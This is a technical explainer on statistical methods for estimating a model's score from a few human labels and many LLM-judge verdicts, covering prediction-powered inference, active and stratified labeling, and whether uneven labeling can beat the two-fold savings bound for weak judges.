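# Can uncertainty-guided human labeling save more than half the labels when the AI judge is weaker than the model it grades?

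## Estimating a model's score from few human labels and many AI verdicts

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, one AI language model grades the outputs of another. Developers use it because human grading is slow and expensive. A developer can run a new model on ten thousand legal questions in an afternoon, but the lawyers who check the answers may get through only a few hundred. An AI judge can grade all ten thousand for very little money, though it makes mistakes. Statistical methods can combine a few trusted human labels with many AI verdicts to estimate the model's score. How many human labels this saves depends on how good the judge is and which items the humans label.

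One model is evaluated on a large pool of N items, each consisting of a prompt and the model's output. Every item has a ground-truth label, 1 if the output is good and 0 if it is not, which usually takes a human expert to determine. The AI judge also gives a verdict on every item, either a plain 0 or 1 or a score in between. The goal is to estimate the model's true score b, the share of items whose ground-truth label is 1. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out that this setup covers a lot of real evaluation. A label of 1 can mean a correct exam answer, a response that beat a rival model's response, or a safe reply to a dangerous request.

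### Why the judge's own average is biased

The simplest way to estimate b without human labels is to take the share of outputs that the judge approves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a judge that wrongly approves 30% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If the evaluated model's true score is 0.9, the judge approves 90% of the good outputs and 30% of the bad ones, which gives an estimate of 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84, which is too low. If the true score is 0.5, the estimate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, which is too high. The two kinds of mistake cancel only at a true score of 0.75. Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this bias. In the first example, it would only measure the 0.84 more precisely.

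Real errors can be much larger. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's reasoning on multiple-choice law questions with known answers. Gemma answered 33% of the questions correctly, but the judge approved 72% of its answers, mostly because it accepted about seven in ten of the wrong ones.

A judge can have a high agreement rate (the share of items on which verdict and ground-truth label match) and still misestimate a model's average score. If it agrees with the humans on 90% of items, its mistakes on the remaining 10% may all be in the same direction, which would put its average off by 10 points. The direction can differ between evaluated models. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, such a judge can reliably rank only models whose true scores are more than 20 points apart.

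### The human mean and the judge's correction

The opposite approach ignores the judge. Draw n items uniformly at random, get their ground-truth labels and average them. This plain human mean is unbiased, meaning that it equals b on average over repeated draws, and its variance is

b(1 − b)/n.

With b = 0.9 and n = 400, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points. Halving that interval takes four times as many labels, which is why people want to use the judge's verdicts too.

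Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the human labels to measure how far off the judge is:

PPI estimate = (judge's average over all items) + (average of label minus verdict over the labeled items).

The second term is the correction. Suppose the judge approves 8,400 of 10,000 outputs from the same model, whose true score is 0.9. Humans label 400 outputs drawn at random and find 362 good, while the judge approved 340 of those 400. The correction is 22/400 = 0.055, so the estimate is 0.84 + 0.055 = 0.895. Because the labeled outputs are a random sample, the judge's average error on them equals, in expectation, its average error on the whole pool, however biased the judge is.

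The correction adds sampling error because it is an average over only n items. Each labeled item contributes 0 where the judge was right and +1 or −1 where it was wrong. For this judge and this model, the variance of that contribution is about 0.116, compared with b(1 − b) = 0.09 for the human label alone. Plain PPI would therefore do worse here than using only the human labels.

The remedy is to trust the judge only partly. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, put a weight λ on the judge, which gives

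human mean + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average over the labeled items).

At λ = 0 this is the plain human mean, and at λ = 1 it is PPI. The bracket indicates whether the labeled sample happens to be better or worse than the pool. In the example, the judge approved 85% of the labeled outputs and 84% of the pool, so the sample was probably a little too good and the estimate should come down slightly. The bracket averages zero over repeated draws, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. When the pool is much larger than the labeled sample, the best λ is the covariance of label and verdict divided by the variance of the verdict. Here that is 0.40, which gives an estimate of 0.905 − 0.004 = 0.901 and reduces the variance per label from 0.09 to 0.068. In practice the evaluator also has to estimate λ from the labels, which adds noise when there are few of them, as Liu, Zou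 and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*.

### From variance to labels saved

The efficiency factor of a method is the variance of the plain human mean divided by the variance of the method's estimate, at the same number of human labels. For the example, it is 0.09/0.068, or about 1.32. Both variances are inversely proportional to the number of human labels, so the factor is also the ratio of labels needed for equal precision. Uniform human labeling would need about 528 labels to be as precise as the judge-assisted estimate is with 400.

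The share of labels saved is 1 − 1/factor. It equals the relative fall in variance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows for comparisons between translation systems. A factor of 1.32 saves 24% of the labels, a factor of 2 saves 50%, and a factor of 4 saves 75%. Going from 2 to 4 therefore saves another quarter of the original labels, which is half of those still needed at a factor of 2. The factor counts only human labels and excludes the cost of the judge's verdicts.

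### Labeling some items more often than others

So far, every item has had the same chance of getting a human label, which looks wasteful. If the judge scores one output at 0.99 and another at 0.5, a human label on the second will probably be more informative. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) criticizes ordinary PPI because it can put human effort into items that the judge already gets right.

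Simply hand-picking the doubtful items would ruin the correction, though. PPI can correct for a badly biased judge only if the labeled items are drawn at random. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs a case where a judge's bias toward long answers hides the benefit of a plain-writing feature. Fifteen randomly drawn human labels per condition are enough to correct for the bias and show that the feature helps. Labeling the fifteen most doubtful items instead would have measured the judge's error on doubtful items, which may be very different from its error on the rest.

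Active labeling keeps the randomness but lets the chances differ. Each item i gets its own labeling chance πᵢ, usually higher where the judge seems unsure, and a random draw then decides whether a human labels it. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, add up the following quantity for every item and divide the total by N:

verdict + (label − verdict)/πᵢ if the item got a label, and the verdict alone if it did not.

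Dividing each correction by the item's chance of being labeled compensates for the uneven selection. If an item has a one-in-four chance of being labeled, its correction counts four times when it is labeled and not at all otherwise, so it counts once on average. Survey statisticians have used this method, called inverse-probability weighting, since the 1950s.

We can check this by hand with four items. Their chances of being labeled, shown below, add up to 2, so the evaluator collects two human labels on average.

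| Item | Judge's verdict | Ground-truth label | Correction | Labeling chance | Correction ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/4 | −4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1/2 | +2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |

The true score is 3/4, and the judge's verdicts average 2/4. Item D always gets a label and item A's correction is zero, so the estimate depends only on whether B and C get labels:

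- neither does (probability 3/8): (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75
- only C does (probability 3/8): (2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.25
- only B does (probability 1/8): (2 − 4 + 1)/4 = −0.25
- both do (probability 1/8): (2 − 4 + 2 + 1)/4 = 0.25

These average exactly 0.75 when weighted by their probabilities. Without the division, the average would be 0.81, because B's correction would be included only a quarter of the time and C's only half the time.

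Two of the four estimates are impossible as scores. That is partly because four items is a tiny pool, but it also points to the weakness of the method. Item B is a mistake by the judge on an item that the evaluator thought safe to skip, and on the rare occasions when a human catches it, it counts fourfold. Zrnic and Candès give the variance as

(1/N) × [b(1 − b) + average of (label − verdict)² × (1/π − 1)].

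A large judge error barely affects the estimate's precision where π is near 1 but reduces it a lot where π is small. The gain from active labeling therefore depends on giving a low chance of human labeling only to items the judge gets right. If every item has the same chance n/N, the method reduces to PPI, except that the number of labels varies a little around n.

Every item must have a nonzero chance of getting a human label. If item B could never get one, the estimates in the example would average 1.0 instead of 0.75, and nothing in the collected data would reveal the error. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) build this requirement into their version of the estimator, designed for grading AI systems.

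### Strata

A simpler way to direct labels is to sort the items into groups, or strata, and fix in advance how many labels each stratum gets. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with the example of a judge that can tell whether an answer about the capital of France is right but is poor at grading advice on cooking a hamburger. The strata can be topics or bands of the judge's score. The evaluator draws items uniformly at random within each stratum and averages their labels. The estimate is the mean of these averages, weighted by each stratum's share of the pool.

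Suppose the judge is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 outputs and unsure about the other 2,000, and there is money for 100 human labels. Proportional quotas would give the confident stratum 80 labels and the unsure stratum 20. An evaluator who wants more information about the unsure stratum might label 50 outputs from each instead. If the humans then find 48 good outputs in the confident sample and 25 in the unsure one, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.868. The raw share of good outputs among the 100 labeled ones is only 0.73, because unsure outputs make up half the sample but a fifth of the pool. Weighting by stratum size is equivalent to dividing each label by its chance of being collected. That chance was 1 in 160 for confident outputs and 1 in 40 for unsure ones, so multiplying the labels (1 for good, 0 for bad) by 160 and 40 before averaging over the pool also gives 0.868.

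Liu and colleagues call this estimate the stratified human mean. It is unbiased under any quotas, equal or not, provided that every stratum gets labels and that the evaluator sets the quotas before seeing any of them. The judge's scores serve only to form the groups, and the averages themselves contain nothing but human labels. (One can also run PPI inside each stratum with a separate λ, as Fisch and colleagues do.)

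Proportional quotas save labels by preventing any stratum from being over-represented by chance, so the difference between the strata's averages no longer adds noise. They do this without sending extra labels to the doubtful items. Unequal quotas also move labels to the strata where outcomes vary most. If 96% and 50% are the true shares in the example, proportional quotas have an efficiency factor of about 1.42, and the 50–50 split has one of about 1.66. Unequal quotas are riskier, however, because an evaluator who wrongly believes a stratum is nearly uniform will give it too few labels.

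### The question in exact form

Dorner and colleagues study the case where the judge is no better than the model it grades. They assume that the judge's agreement rate is at least one half and at most b. They intend this weak-judge premise for the frontier of AI development, where a newly released model may well outperform every available judge. The running example satisfies the premise because its agreement rate is 88% and its true score is 90%. Under this premise, the efficiency factor is at most 2 with uniform labeling, and they name other sampling strategies as a possible way around the limit.

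Can using the judge's uncertainty to choose which items humans label give an unbiased estimate with a variance below b(1 − b)/(2n), under the same premise and with the same number n of human labels on average?

Here the baseline is uniform human labeling with no judge, which has variance b(1 − b)/n, but many experiments use a different one. Liu and colleagues measure most of their gains against a stratified mean with proportional quotas, and others compare active labeling with uniform PPI. In the running example, uniform PPI with the best λ already has a factor of 1.32, so an active method that needed 30% fewer labels than uniform PPI would reach about 1.9, still short of 2.

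## The proof that uniform labeling saves at most half

Dorner and colleagues prove the two-fold bound in two steps. They first show that, with uniform labeling, the correlation between labels and verdicts limits how many labels any unbiased method can save. Then they show that the verdicts of a judge satisfying the weak-judge premise can't correlate with the labels strongly enough to save more than half. A separate argument covers judges that report probabilities.

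### The best possible estimator

If the judge gives a plain 0 or 1, three numbers describe how labels and verdicts go together: the true score b, the share p of good outputs that the judge approves, and the share q of bad outputs that it rejects. In the running example, b = 0.9, p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, so the pool divides like this:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | bp = 0.81 | b(1 − p) = 0.09 |
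| Bad output | (1 − b)(1 − q) = 0.03 | (1 − b)q = 0.07 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The evaluator knows the exact cell for the n items with human labels, and only the column for the rest. The values of b, p and q are unknown at the start.

Theorem 5 applies the Cramér-Rao bound, a classical result in statistics that sets a floor on the variance of any unbiased estimator. The floor depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the unknown numbers change. Because the items are independent random draws, their information adds up, so Dorner and colleagues compute it for one labeled item and for one item with only a verdict, multiply each by the number of such items, and sum. The result is a 3 × 3 matrix, since there are three unknowns. Inverting it gives the variance floor for estimates of b.

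The inversion accounts for the fact that p and q are unknown too. A high approval rate can come from a good model or from a lenient judge, and the evaluator has to use up some of the information in the labels to tell the two apart. After a lot of algebra, for which the authors used software, the floor comes out as

b(1 − b)/n × [1 − (1 − n/N) × ρ²],

where N is the size of the whole pool and ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. This is exactly the variance of weighted PPI at the best λ. No other unbiased estimator can get more out of the same data, and the efficiency factor is therefore at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

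In the running example, ρ² is 0.24. The factor is 1.30 with 400 labels and a pool of 10,000, and it would be 1.32 with an infinite pool, so having the judge grade millions more outputs would barely increase it.

It is possible to see why without the matrix. Suppose the pool is so large that the evaluator knows the judge's approval rate exactly. Then

b = 0.84 × r₁ + 0.16 × r₀,

where r₁ is the share of good outputs among those the judge approves and r₀ is the share among those it rejects. Only human labels can reveal r₁ and r₀. Here they are 0.964 and 0.5625. These are recalibrated probabilities: r is the actual chance that an item's label is 1, given what the judge reported for it. Within each group the labels still vary, with residual variance v = r(1 − r), which is 0.034 for approved outputs and 0.246 for rejected ones. Averaged over all items, this gives E[v] = 0.068. The best variance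 with n uniformly drawn labels is E[v]/n, and 0.09/0.068 is the same factor of 1.32. For binary verdicts, E[v] always equals b(1 − b)(1 − ρ²), so the two calculations agree.

Before language models served as judges, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied essentially the same estimator in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, using older metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by its overlap with a reference text. They proved that no unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance. Theorem 5 strengthens this result for binary labels and verdicts, where weighted PPI is optimal in every case, not just the worst one. Chaganty et al. also noted that halving the labels requires a correlation of at least 0.707, whose square is one half. The metrics of 2018 fell far below that and saved only 7–13% of the labels. Even a metric that tracked the average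 human opinion perfectly would have reduced the labels needed by a factor of only about 3, because the human raters often disagreed with each other.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived the same limit differently, using semiparametric efficiency theory, which gives the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. Their limit also covers methods slightly biased in small samples, such as weighted PPI when the evaluator estimates λ from the labels. For binary verdicts, weighted PPI, maximum likelihood and an estimator built directly from r all reach this limit. In simulations with 2,000 items and 20 to 200 human labels, weighted PPI and the r-based estimator gave nearly identical confidence intervals, typically 35–55% narrower than those of plain PPI.

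With graded scores, weighted PPI can fall short of the limit because it can only rescale the judge's scores, and the relation between score and r may be curved. Binary verdicts avoid this problem because a straight line can pass through any two points. With graded scores, an evaluator who estimates r well from the labels can still reach the limit of E[v]/n.

### Why a weak judge's correlation stays low

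Theorem 6 states that under the weak-judge premise (an agreement rate between one half and b), ρ² is at most 1/2. Corollary 7 combines this with Theorem 5 to get the two-fold bound.

Under the weak-judge premise, the judge agrees with the ground truth no more often than a judge that approves every output, which would agree on a share b of the items. If the model gets 9,000 of 10,000 outputs right, the evaluator is trying to count 1,000 bad outputs using a judge that makes at least 1,000 mistakes.

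Dorner and colleagues write ρ² in terms of q, the agreement rate, and the gap between that rate and b, then maximize it one variable at a time. For any fixed agreement rate and gap, ρ² is highest when q is 0 or 1.

- If q = 0, the judge approves every bad output, and ρ² is never above 1/9.
- If q = 1, the judge rejects every bad output, and all its mistakes are rejections of good ones. When the agreement rate is above two thirds, ρ² is highest if the gap is zero. It is then (2b − 1)/(2b), which approaches 1/2 as b approaches 1. (With lower agreement rates, ρ² is at most 1/4.)

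So the most useful weak judge makes as many mistakes as the model and never approves a bad output. For b = 0.9, it would reject all 1,000 bad outputs along with 1,000 good ones. The 8,000 approved outputs are all good and have no residual variance, while the 2,000 rejected outputs are half good and half bad, with v = 1/4. This gives E[v] = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so even this judge reduces the number of labels by a factor of only 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, a saving of 44%.

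### Judges that report probabilities

A judge that must answer 0 or 1 discards information. Theorem 10 extends the two-fold bound to judges that report a score between 0 and 1, and its proof shows why the factor is 2.

The plain agreement rate makes little sense for scores, so Dorner and colleagues replace it with soft agreement. They convert every score to its recalibrated probability r. Soft agreement is the average probability that the recalibrated judge assigns to the true label. For each item, this probability is r if the label is 1 and 1 − r if it is 0.

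Take all the items with the same r. A share r of them have label 1 and contribute r each. The rest, a share 1 − r, contribute 1 − r each. Their average is

r² + (1 − r)² = 1 − 2r(1 − r) = 1 − 2v.

Averaging over the pool gives

soft agreement = 1 − 2E[v].

If soft agreement is at most b, E[v] must be at least (1 − b)/2. The lowest possible variance with n labels is E[v]/n, compared with b(1 − b)/n for the plain human mean, so

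efficiency factor ≤ b(1 − b) ÷ (1 − b)/2 = 2b.

For b = 0.9, E[v] is at least 0.05 and the factor is at most 1.8, which is exactly what the ideal binary judge achieves. The limit is close to 2 only for nearly perfect models and is much lower for mediocre ones. It is 1.5 for a model with a true score of 0.75, which means saving at most a third of the labels, and 1.2 for a score of 0.6. At 0.5, a weak judge can't save any labels.

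Dorner and colleagues also prove that any binary judge satisfying the weak-judge premise has a soft agreement of at most b. The short argument therefore covers binary verdicts too, where it gives the sharper limit of 2b. For graded scores, they claim the bound only for PPI because they found it too hard to extend Theorem 5 to every unbiased estimator. Chen and colleagues' large-sample limit closes most of this gap because it is E[v]/n for any kind of score. So if soft agreement is at most b, no well-behaved estimator can beat 2b in large samples with uniform labeling.

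The premise about soft agreement concerns the recalibrated scores, so the agreement rate of a graded judge's verdicts isn't enough to tell whether the two-fold bound holds. A judge might score every bad output between 0.6 and 0.8 and every good one above 0.8. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it approves everything, so its agreement rate is b and it looks weak. But its scores separate good outputs from bad ones perfectly, so after recalibration its soft agreement is 1 and Theorem 10 doesn't apply.

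### Stronger judges

The same algebra bounds the factor when the judge is better than the model. If the judge's soft error rate (one minus soft agreement) is at least ε times the model's error rate, with ε no greater than 1, then E[v] is at least ε(1 − b)/2 and the factor is at most 2b/ε. Dorner and colleagues state the simpler bound 2/ε. For a judge with half the model's error rate, the factor is at most 4, or 3.6 if b = 0.9.

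With a large pool and recalibrated scores, there is even an exact formula:

efficiency factor = 2b × (model's error rate)/(judge's soft error rate).

The judge in the running example has a soft error rate of 13.7%, compared with the model's 10%, and 1.8 × 10/13.7 again gives 1.32. For this ratio to exceed 2 with uniform labeling, the judge would need a soft error rate below 9%. The possible savings grow steadily as the judge improves, without a jump at the point where judge and model are equally good.

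### When the judge knows nothing that the model doesn't

The ideal weak judge makes its mistakes in a very convenient pattern. Dorner and colleagues also analyze a much less convenient pattern, in which the model is right wherever the judge is right. They cite earlier findings that this pattern mostly holds when one real classifier beats another.

Suppose the task is 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The judge answers each question itself and approves the model's answer if it matches. The judge gets 8,000 questions right, and the model gets the same 8,000 right plus another 1,000. Both are wrong on the last 1,000, and since there are only two possible answers, they agree, so the judge approves all of the model's wrong answers. It rejects only the 1,000 answers on which the model is right and the judge is wrong.

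The verdicts are still slightly informative, because a rejected answer is certain to be good while an approved one is good with probability 8/9. The efficiency factor is 1.01. In this pattern the factor can never exceed 1.125, a saving of 11%, and it approaches that limit only when the judge is barely better than guessing and the model's true score is 0.75. The judge's average approval rate ranks models in the wrong order. If the model improved from 90% to 95%, the approval rate would fall from 90% to 85%.

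This limit depends on having only two possible answers. With four options, the model and the judge can choose different wrong answers, in which case the judge correctly rejects the model's answer.

### High agreement guarantees nothing

A high agreement rate with humans, which people often cite to justify using an AI judge, does not guarantee that the judge saves any labels. Proposition 8 shows that for any agreement rate of at least one half and below 1, there is a judge with that rate that saves none, even though its average score is exactly right.

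The proof uses a judge that approves outputs at random with probability b, the model's true score. If the true score is 0.95, the judge approves 95% of the good outputs and 95% of the bad ones. Its approval rate therefore equals the true score, and it agrees with the ground truth on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. But approved and rejected outputs are equally likely to be good, so its verdicts give no information about which ones are good.

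Although the judge's average is correct, the evaluator doesn't know that and so can't rely on it. The judge's bias varies from model to model, so the evaluator has to measure it for each model with human labels. For this judge, that takes as many labels as measuring b directly.

Here are five possible judges for the same model with 9,000 good and 1,000 bad outputs. The factors are for a very large pool with these proportions.

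| Judge | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | Agreement rate | Efficiency factor | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weak judge | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.80 | 44% |
| Running example | 700 | 900 | 88% | 1.32 | 24% |
| Right only where the model is right | 0 | 1,000 | 80% | 1.01 | 1% |
| Approves 90% at random | 100 | 900 | 82% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 1.00 | 0% |

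The first and last judges have the same agreement rate, yet one saves 44% of the labels and the other saves none.

A better guide is the average of p and q, which Dorner and colleagues call balanced agreement (B). It is one half for any judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels, however often they match. ρ² lies between 4b(1 − b)(2B − 1)² and |2B − 1|. In the running example, B is 0.8, so ρ² must be between 0.13 and 0.60, and its true value is 0.24. In their measurements, the actual factor was usually much closer to the lower end. They also show that if B is at least one half, ρ² can't exceed the smaller of p and q. A judge that catches only three in ten bad outputs then has a factor of at most 1.43, even if it never rejects a good one.

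### What the proof assumes

The proof is not specific to language models. Dorner and colleagues point out that it applies equally to crowdworkers who are cheaper and less accurate than experts. But it relies on five other assumptions.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform labeling | Makes the labeled items a random sample of the pool, so that the variance floor depends on the plain average of v | Labels can go mainly to items with high v, and E[v]/n is no longer the floor |
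| Unbiasedness | Allows the use of the Cramér-Rao bound | A biased estimator can have a lower variance |
| Black-box verdict, with no model of the prompt | Reduces the whole problem to b, p and q | The prompt's topic or difficulty can help to predict the label, which lowers v |
| Binary labels | Fixes the label's variance at b(1 − b) and links v to soft agreement | Agreement no longer determines how much variance remains |
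| Weak-judge premise | Keeps ρ² at or below 1/2 | The limit 1/(1 − ρ²) can be as large as the judge is good |

(Theorem 5 also needs binary verdicts, which Theorem 10 does without.)

A biased estimator can easily beat the bound, but using one is usually a bad idea. An evaluator who always reports 0.9 has zero variance, even if the true value is far from 0.9. The small bias from estimating λ is harmless by comparison. Chaganty and colleagues show that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

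The black-box assumption matters more. Suppose that, among the outputs the ideal weak judge rejects, all the bad ones answer legal questions and all the good ones answer chemistry questions. An evaluator who noticed this could predict every label and would hardly need humans. Chen and colleagues give the formula for this case, which replaces r with a prediction based on both the prompt and the verdict. But the algebra behind Theorem 10 works for any prediction, including this combined one. The limit of 2b therefore still holds under uniform labeling unless the combined prediction's soft agreement exceeds b, which would mean that modeling the prompt had turned a weak judge into a strong one.

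Uniform labeling is the only assumption in the proof that an evaluator can drop without finding a better judge, accepting a biased estimate or collecting a different kind of label, because the evaluator chooses which items humans label.

### What the authors say about other ways of sampling

The paper's abstract is broader than its proof. It says that when the judge is no more accurate than the model, no debiasing method can cut the required labels by more than half. In the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, Dorner and colleagues titled the section containing Theorem 5 "PPI is near-optimal for binary evaluations". The January 2026 revision changes the wording to "non-adaptive binary evaluation" and states that the samples are independent and identically distributed. The original proof already needed such samples, but the revision makes it clearer that the theorem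 doesn't cover evaluators who choose which items to label.

Dorner and colleagues expect only a modest gain from other sampling strategies. They write that stratified PPI might achieve a "somewhat better" factor, for example because a judge that is weaker than the model overall can be stronger in some strata. Theorem 5 still holds inside each stratum, where the labels are a uniform random sample. To see how much stratifying helps, they computed a separate factor for each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam benchmark. When GPT-4 judged a stronger model, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

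That is reasonable evidence about strata based on subject, but it can't settle what happens with strata based on the judge's own verdicts or scores. The authors deliberately measured only what the judge adds within a stratum, leaving out any gain from stratification itself. If the outputs that the ideal weak judge approves form one stratum and those it rejects form another, all the verdicts within each stratum are the same, so the judge adds nothing there and both per-stratum factors are exactly 1. Yet the stratified human mean with proportional quotas has an overall factor of 1.8 compared with uniform labeling. All the remaining variance comes from the rejected outputs, so moving labels to them from the approved ones can raise the overall factor above 2 while both per-stratum factors stay at 1.

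Chaganty and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2018. After proving their estimator was optimal, they asked which of their assumptions might leave room for larger savings. One idea was to use calibrated confidence estimates to sample more adaptively.

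## What the variance formulas allow when labels are placed unevenly

Under uniform labeling, the variance can't go below E[v]/n, where v is an item's residual variance and n is the number of human labels. An evaluator can get below this limit by giving doubtful items a higher chance of being labeled. The reduction depends on how much v differs between items, and the variance formula of Zrnic and Candès gives its exact size for a very large pool.

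### The square-root rule

Write each item's labeling chance as π = a × n/N, so that a is the item's chance relative to uniform labeling. The values of a average 1, which keeps the expected number of labels at n. The variance formula then becomes

(b(1 − b) − average squared error)/N + (1/n) × average of (squared error/a),

where the error is the label minus the prediction that stands in for it. In a very large pool the first term disappears.

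The prediction can be an item's recalibrated probability, r, instead of the judge's raw verdict. A prediction f has an expected squared error of v + (r − f)², which is lowest at f = r. With r as the prediction, the variance is E[v/a]/n. Under uniform labeling, a = 1 everywhere, so the variance is again E[v]/n.

To find the best a, compare two items. Raising a slightly for an item lowers its term v/a at a rate of v/a². As long as this rate is higher for one item than for another, moving some labeling chance to the first item reduces the total. At the optimum, v/a² is therefore the same for all items, which makes a proportional to √v. Since a averages 1, it equals √v/E[√v], and the lowest possible variance is

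(E[√v])²/n.

Zrnic and Candès derive this rule for labels of any kind, with the square root of the expected squared error in place of √v. They call it an oracle rule because it requires knowing r, which the evaluator can only estimate, so the savings calculated from the rule are best cases.

In the running example, v is 0.034 for outputs the judge approves and 0.246 for those it rejects. The rule makes a rejected output 2.7 times as likely to get a label as an approved one, so the rejected outputs, which are 16% of the pool, get 34% of the labels. This raises the efficiency factor from 1.32 to 1.63 and the saving in labels from 24% to 39%.

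The square root matters a lot. If the labeling chance were proportional to v itself, then v/a would equal E[v] for every item, and the variance would be exactly that of uniform labeling. For binary labels, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability for label 1. With r in place of p, this is even more lopsided. Here are the factors for the running example, with r as the prediction in every row:

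| Labeling chance | Rejected relative to approved outputs | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0 | 1.32 |
| Proportional to √v | 2.7 | 1.63 |
| Proportional to v | 7.1 | 1.32 |
| Proportional to the smaller of r and 1 − r | 12.3 | 1.00 |
| Half the previous rule, half uniform | 4.0 | 1.57 |

The fourth rule saves no labels even though it uses the judge's uncertainty perfectly. It labels approved outputs so rarely that each of the few bad ones a human finds among them adds a lot of variance. Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with uniform labeling to protect against underestimated uncertainty, in equal parts by default when labels arrive one at a time. The mixture helps even when the evaluator knows r exactly (last row).

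### The same rule for strata

Suppose a stratum makes up a share w of a very large pool and its labels have standard deviation S. With k labels from that stratum, it contributes w²S²/k to the variance of the stratified human mean. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) minimizes the sum of these contributions for a fixed total of n labels, which makes each stratum's quota proportional to w × S. This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published for survey sampling in 1934. The resulting variance is (Σ wS)²/n, where the sum runs over all strata.

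If all items in a stratum have the same r, then S = √v. Neyman quotas then give (E[√v])²/n and proportional quotas give E[v]/n, as in the item-by-item version. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) accordingly treats the item-by-item rule as the continuous form of Neyman's. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply both forms to labels that arrive in several waves. They label the first wave uniformly because they have no labels yet from which to learn where the predictions fail. For later waves, they estimate the best labeling probability for each item or each stratum.

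In the earlier example with two strata, 8,000 outputs were 96% good and 2,000 were 50% good. Splitting 100 labels evenly gave a factor of 1.66. Neyman allocation would split them 61 to 39 and reach 1.74, so the even split was only about 5% worse. Small departures from the optimal quotas reduce the gain very little, but large ones, such as the fourth rule in the table, can eliminate it.

Strata that are too broad lose some of the benefit. The variance within a stratum is the average v of its items plus the variance of r between them, and the formula that Liu and colleagues use to predict it from judge scores has the same two parts. A stratum that mixes items sure to succeed with items sure to fail can therefore have as much variance as one where every item has a 50% chance of success.

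Running PPI inside each stratum can remove part of the second component. Fisch and colleagues show that the quotas should then follow the standard deviation of the difference between the label and λ times the judge's score, rather than the standard deviation of the label alone. They also prove that stratifying never raises PPI's large-sample variance when quotas are proportional and λ is the same in every stratum, however the evaluator forms the strata. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) similarly concludes that opinion surveys should assign extra human respondents to questions where uncertainty remains after the correction, which aren't always the ones where people's answers vary most.

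Minimizing variance isn't always the right aim. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that proportional quotas are optimal for an error guarantee that assumes nothing about the strata's variances. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies a developer who collects labels until it is clear whether a new model version is better than the old one. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a certain prompt correctly, Neyman allocation would label that prompt about a sixth as often as a very uncertain one. If the judge turned out to be wrong, the estimate would change so much that a valid test has to weigh all its evidence cautiously from the start, even if no such error occurs. The paper's optimal design therefore labels prompts the judge is confident about more often than Neyman allocation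 does. Variance is still the natural measure for estimating a single score from a fixed number of labels.

### When uneven labeling adds a lot

The gain on top of uniform labeling with the same judge is

extra gain = E[v]/(E[√v])².

The extra gain equals 1 plus the squared ratio of the standard deviation of √v to the mean of √v. If v is the same for all items, the extra gain is 1, so uneven labeling doesn't help.

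Moderate differences don't help much either. If √v is twice as large in one half of the pool as in the other, the extra gain is 1.11. If it is three times as large, the extra gain is 1.25, and a tenfold difference gives only 1.67. With the pool split this way, the extra gain can't exceed 2. A larger gain requires the residual variance to be concentrated in a small part of the pool. If a share s of the items has all the residual variance, spread evenly among them, the extra gain is 1/s.

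According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), when the judge explains 80% of the variance in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other, setting a separate labeling rate for each stratum saves up to 12.9% of the human labels compared with a single rate. When it explains 60% and 30%, the saving is barely 2%. Poorly chosen rates can lose most of the saving from using a judge. In an example with 500 items in each stratum, where the judge explains 80% and 30% of the variance, the best design needs 94 human labels to match 200 labels without a judge, while a design that labels the well-predicted stratum more heavily needs 195.

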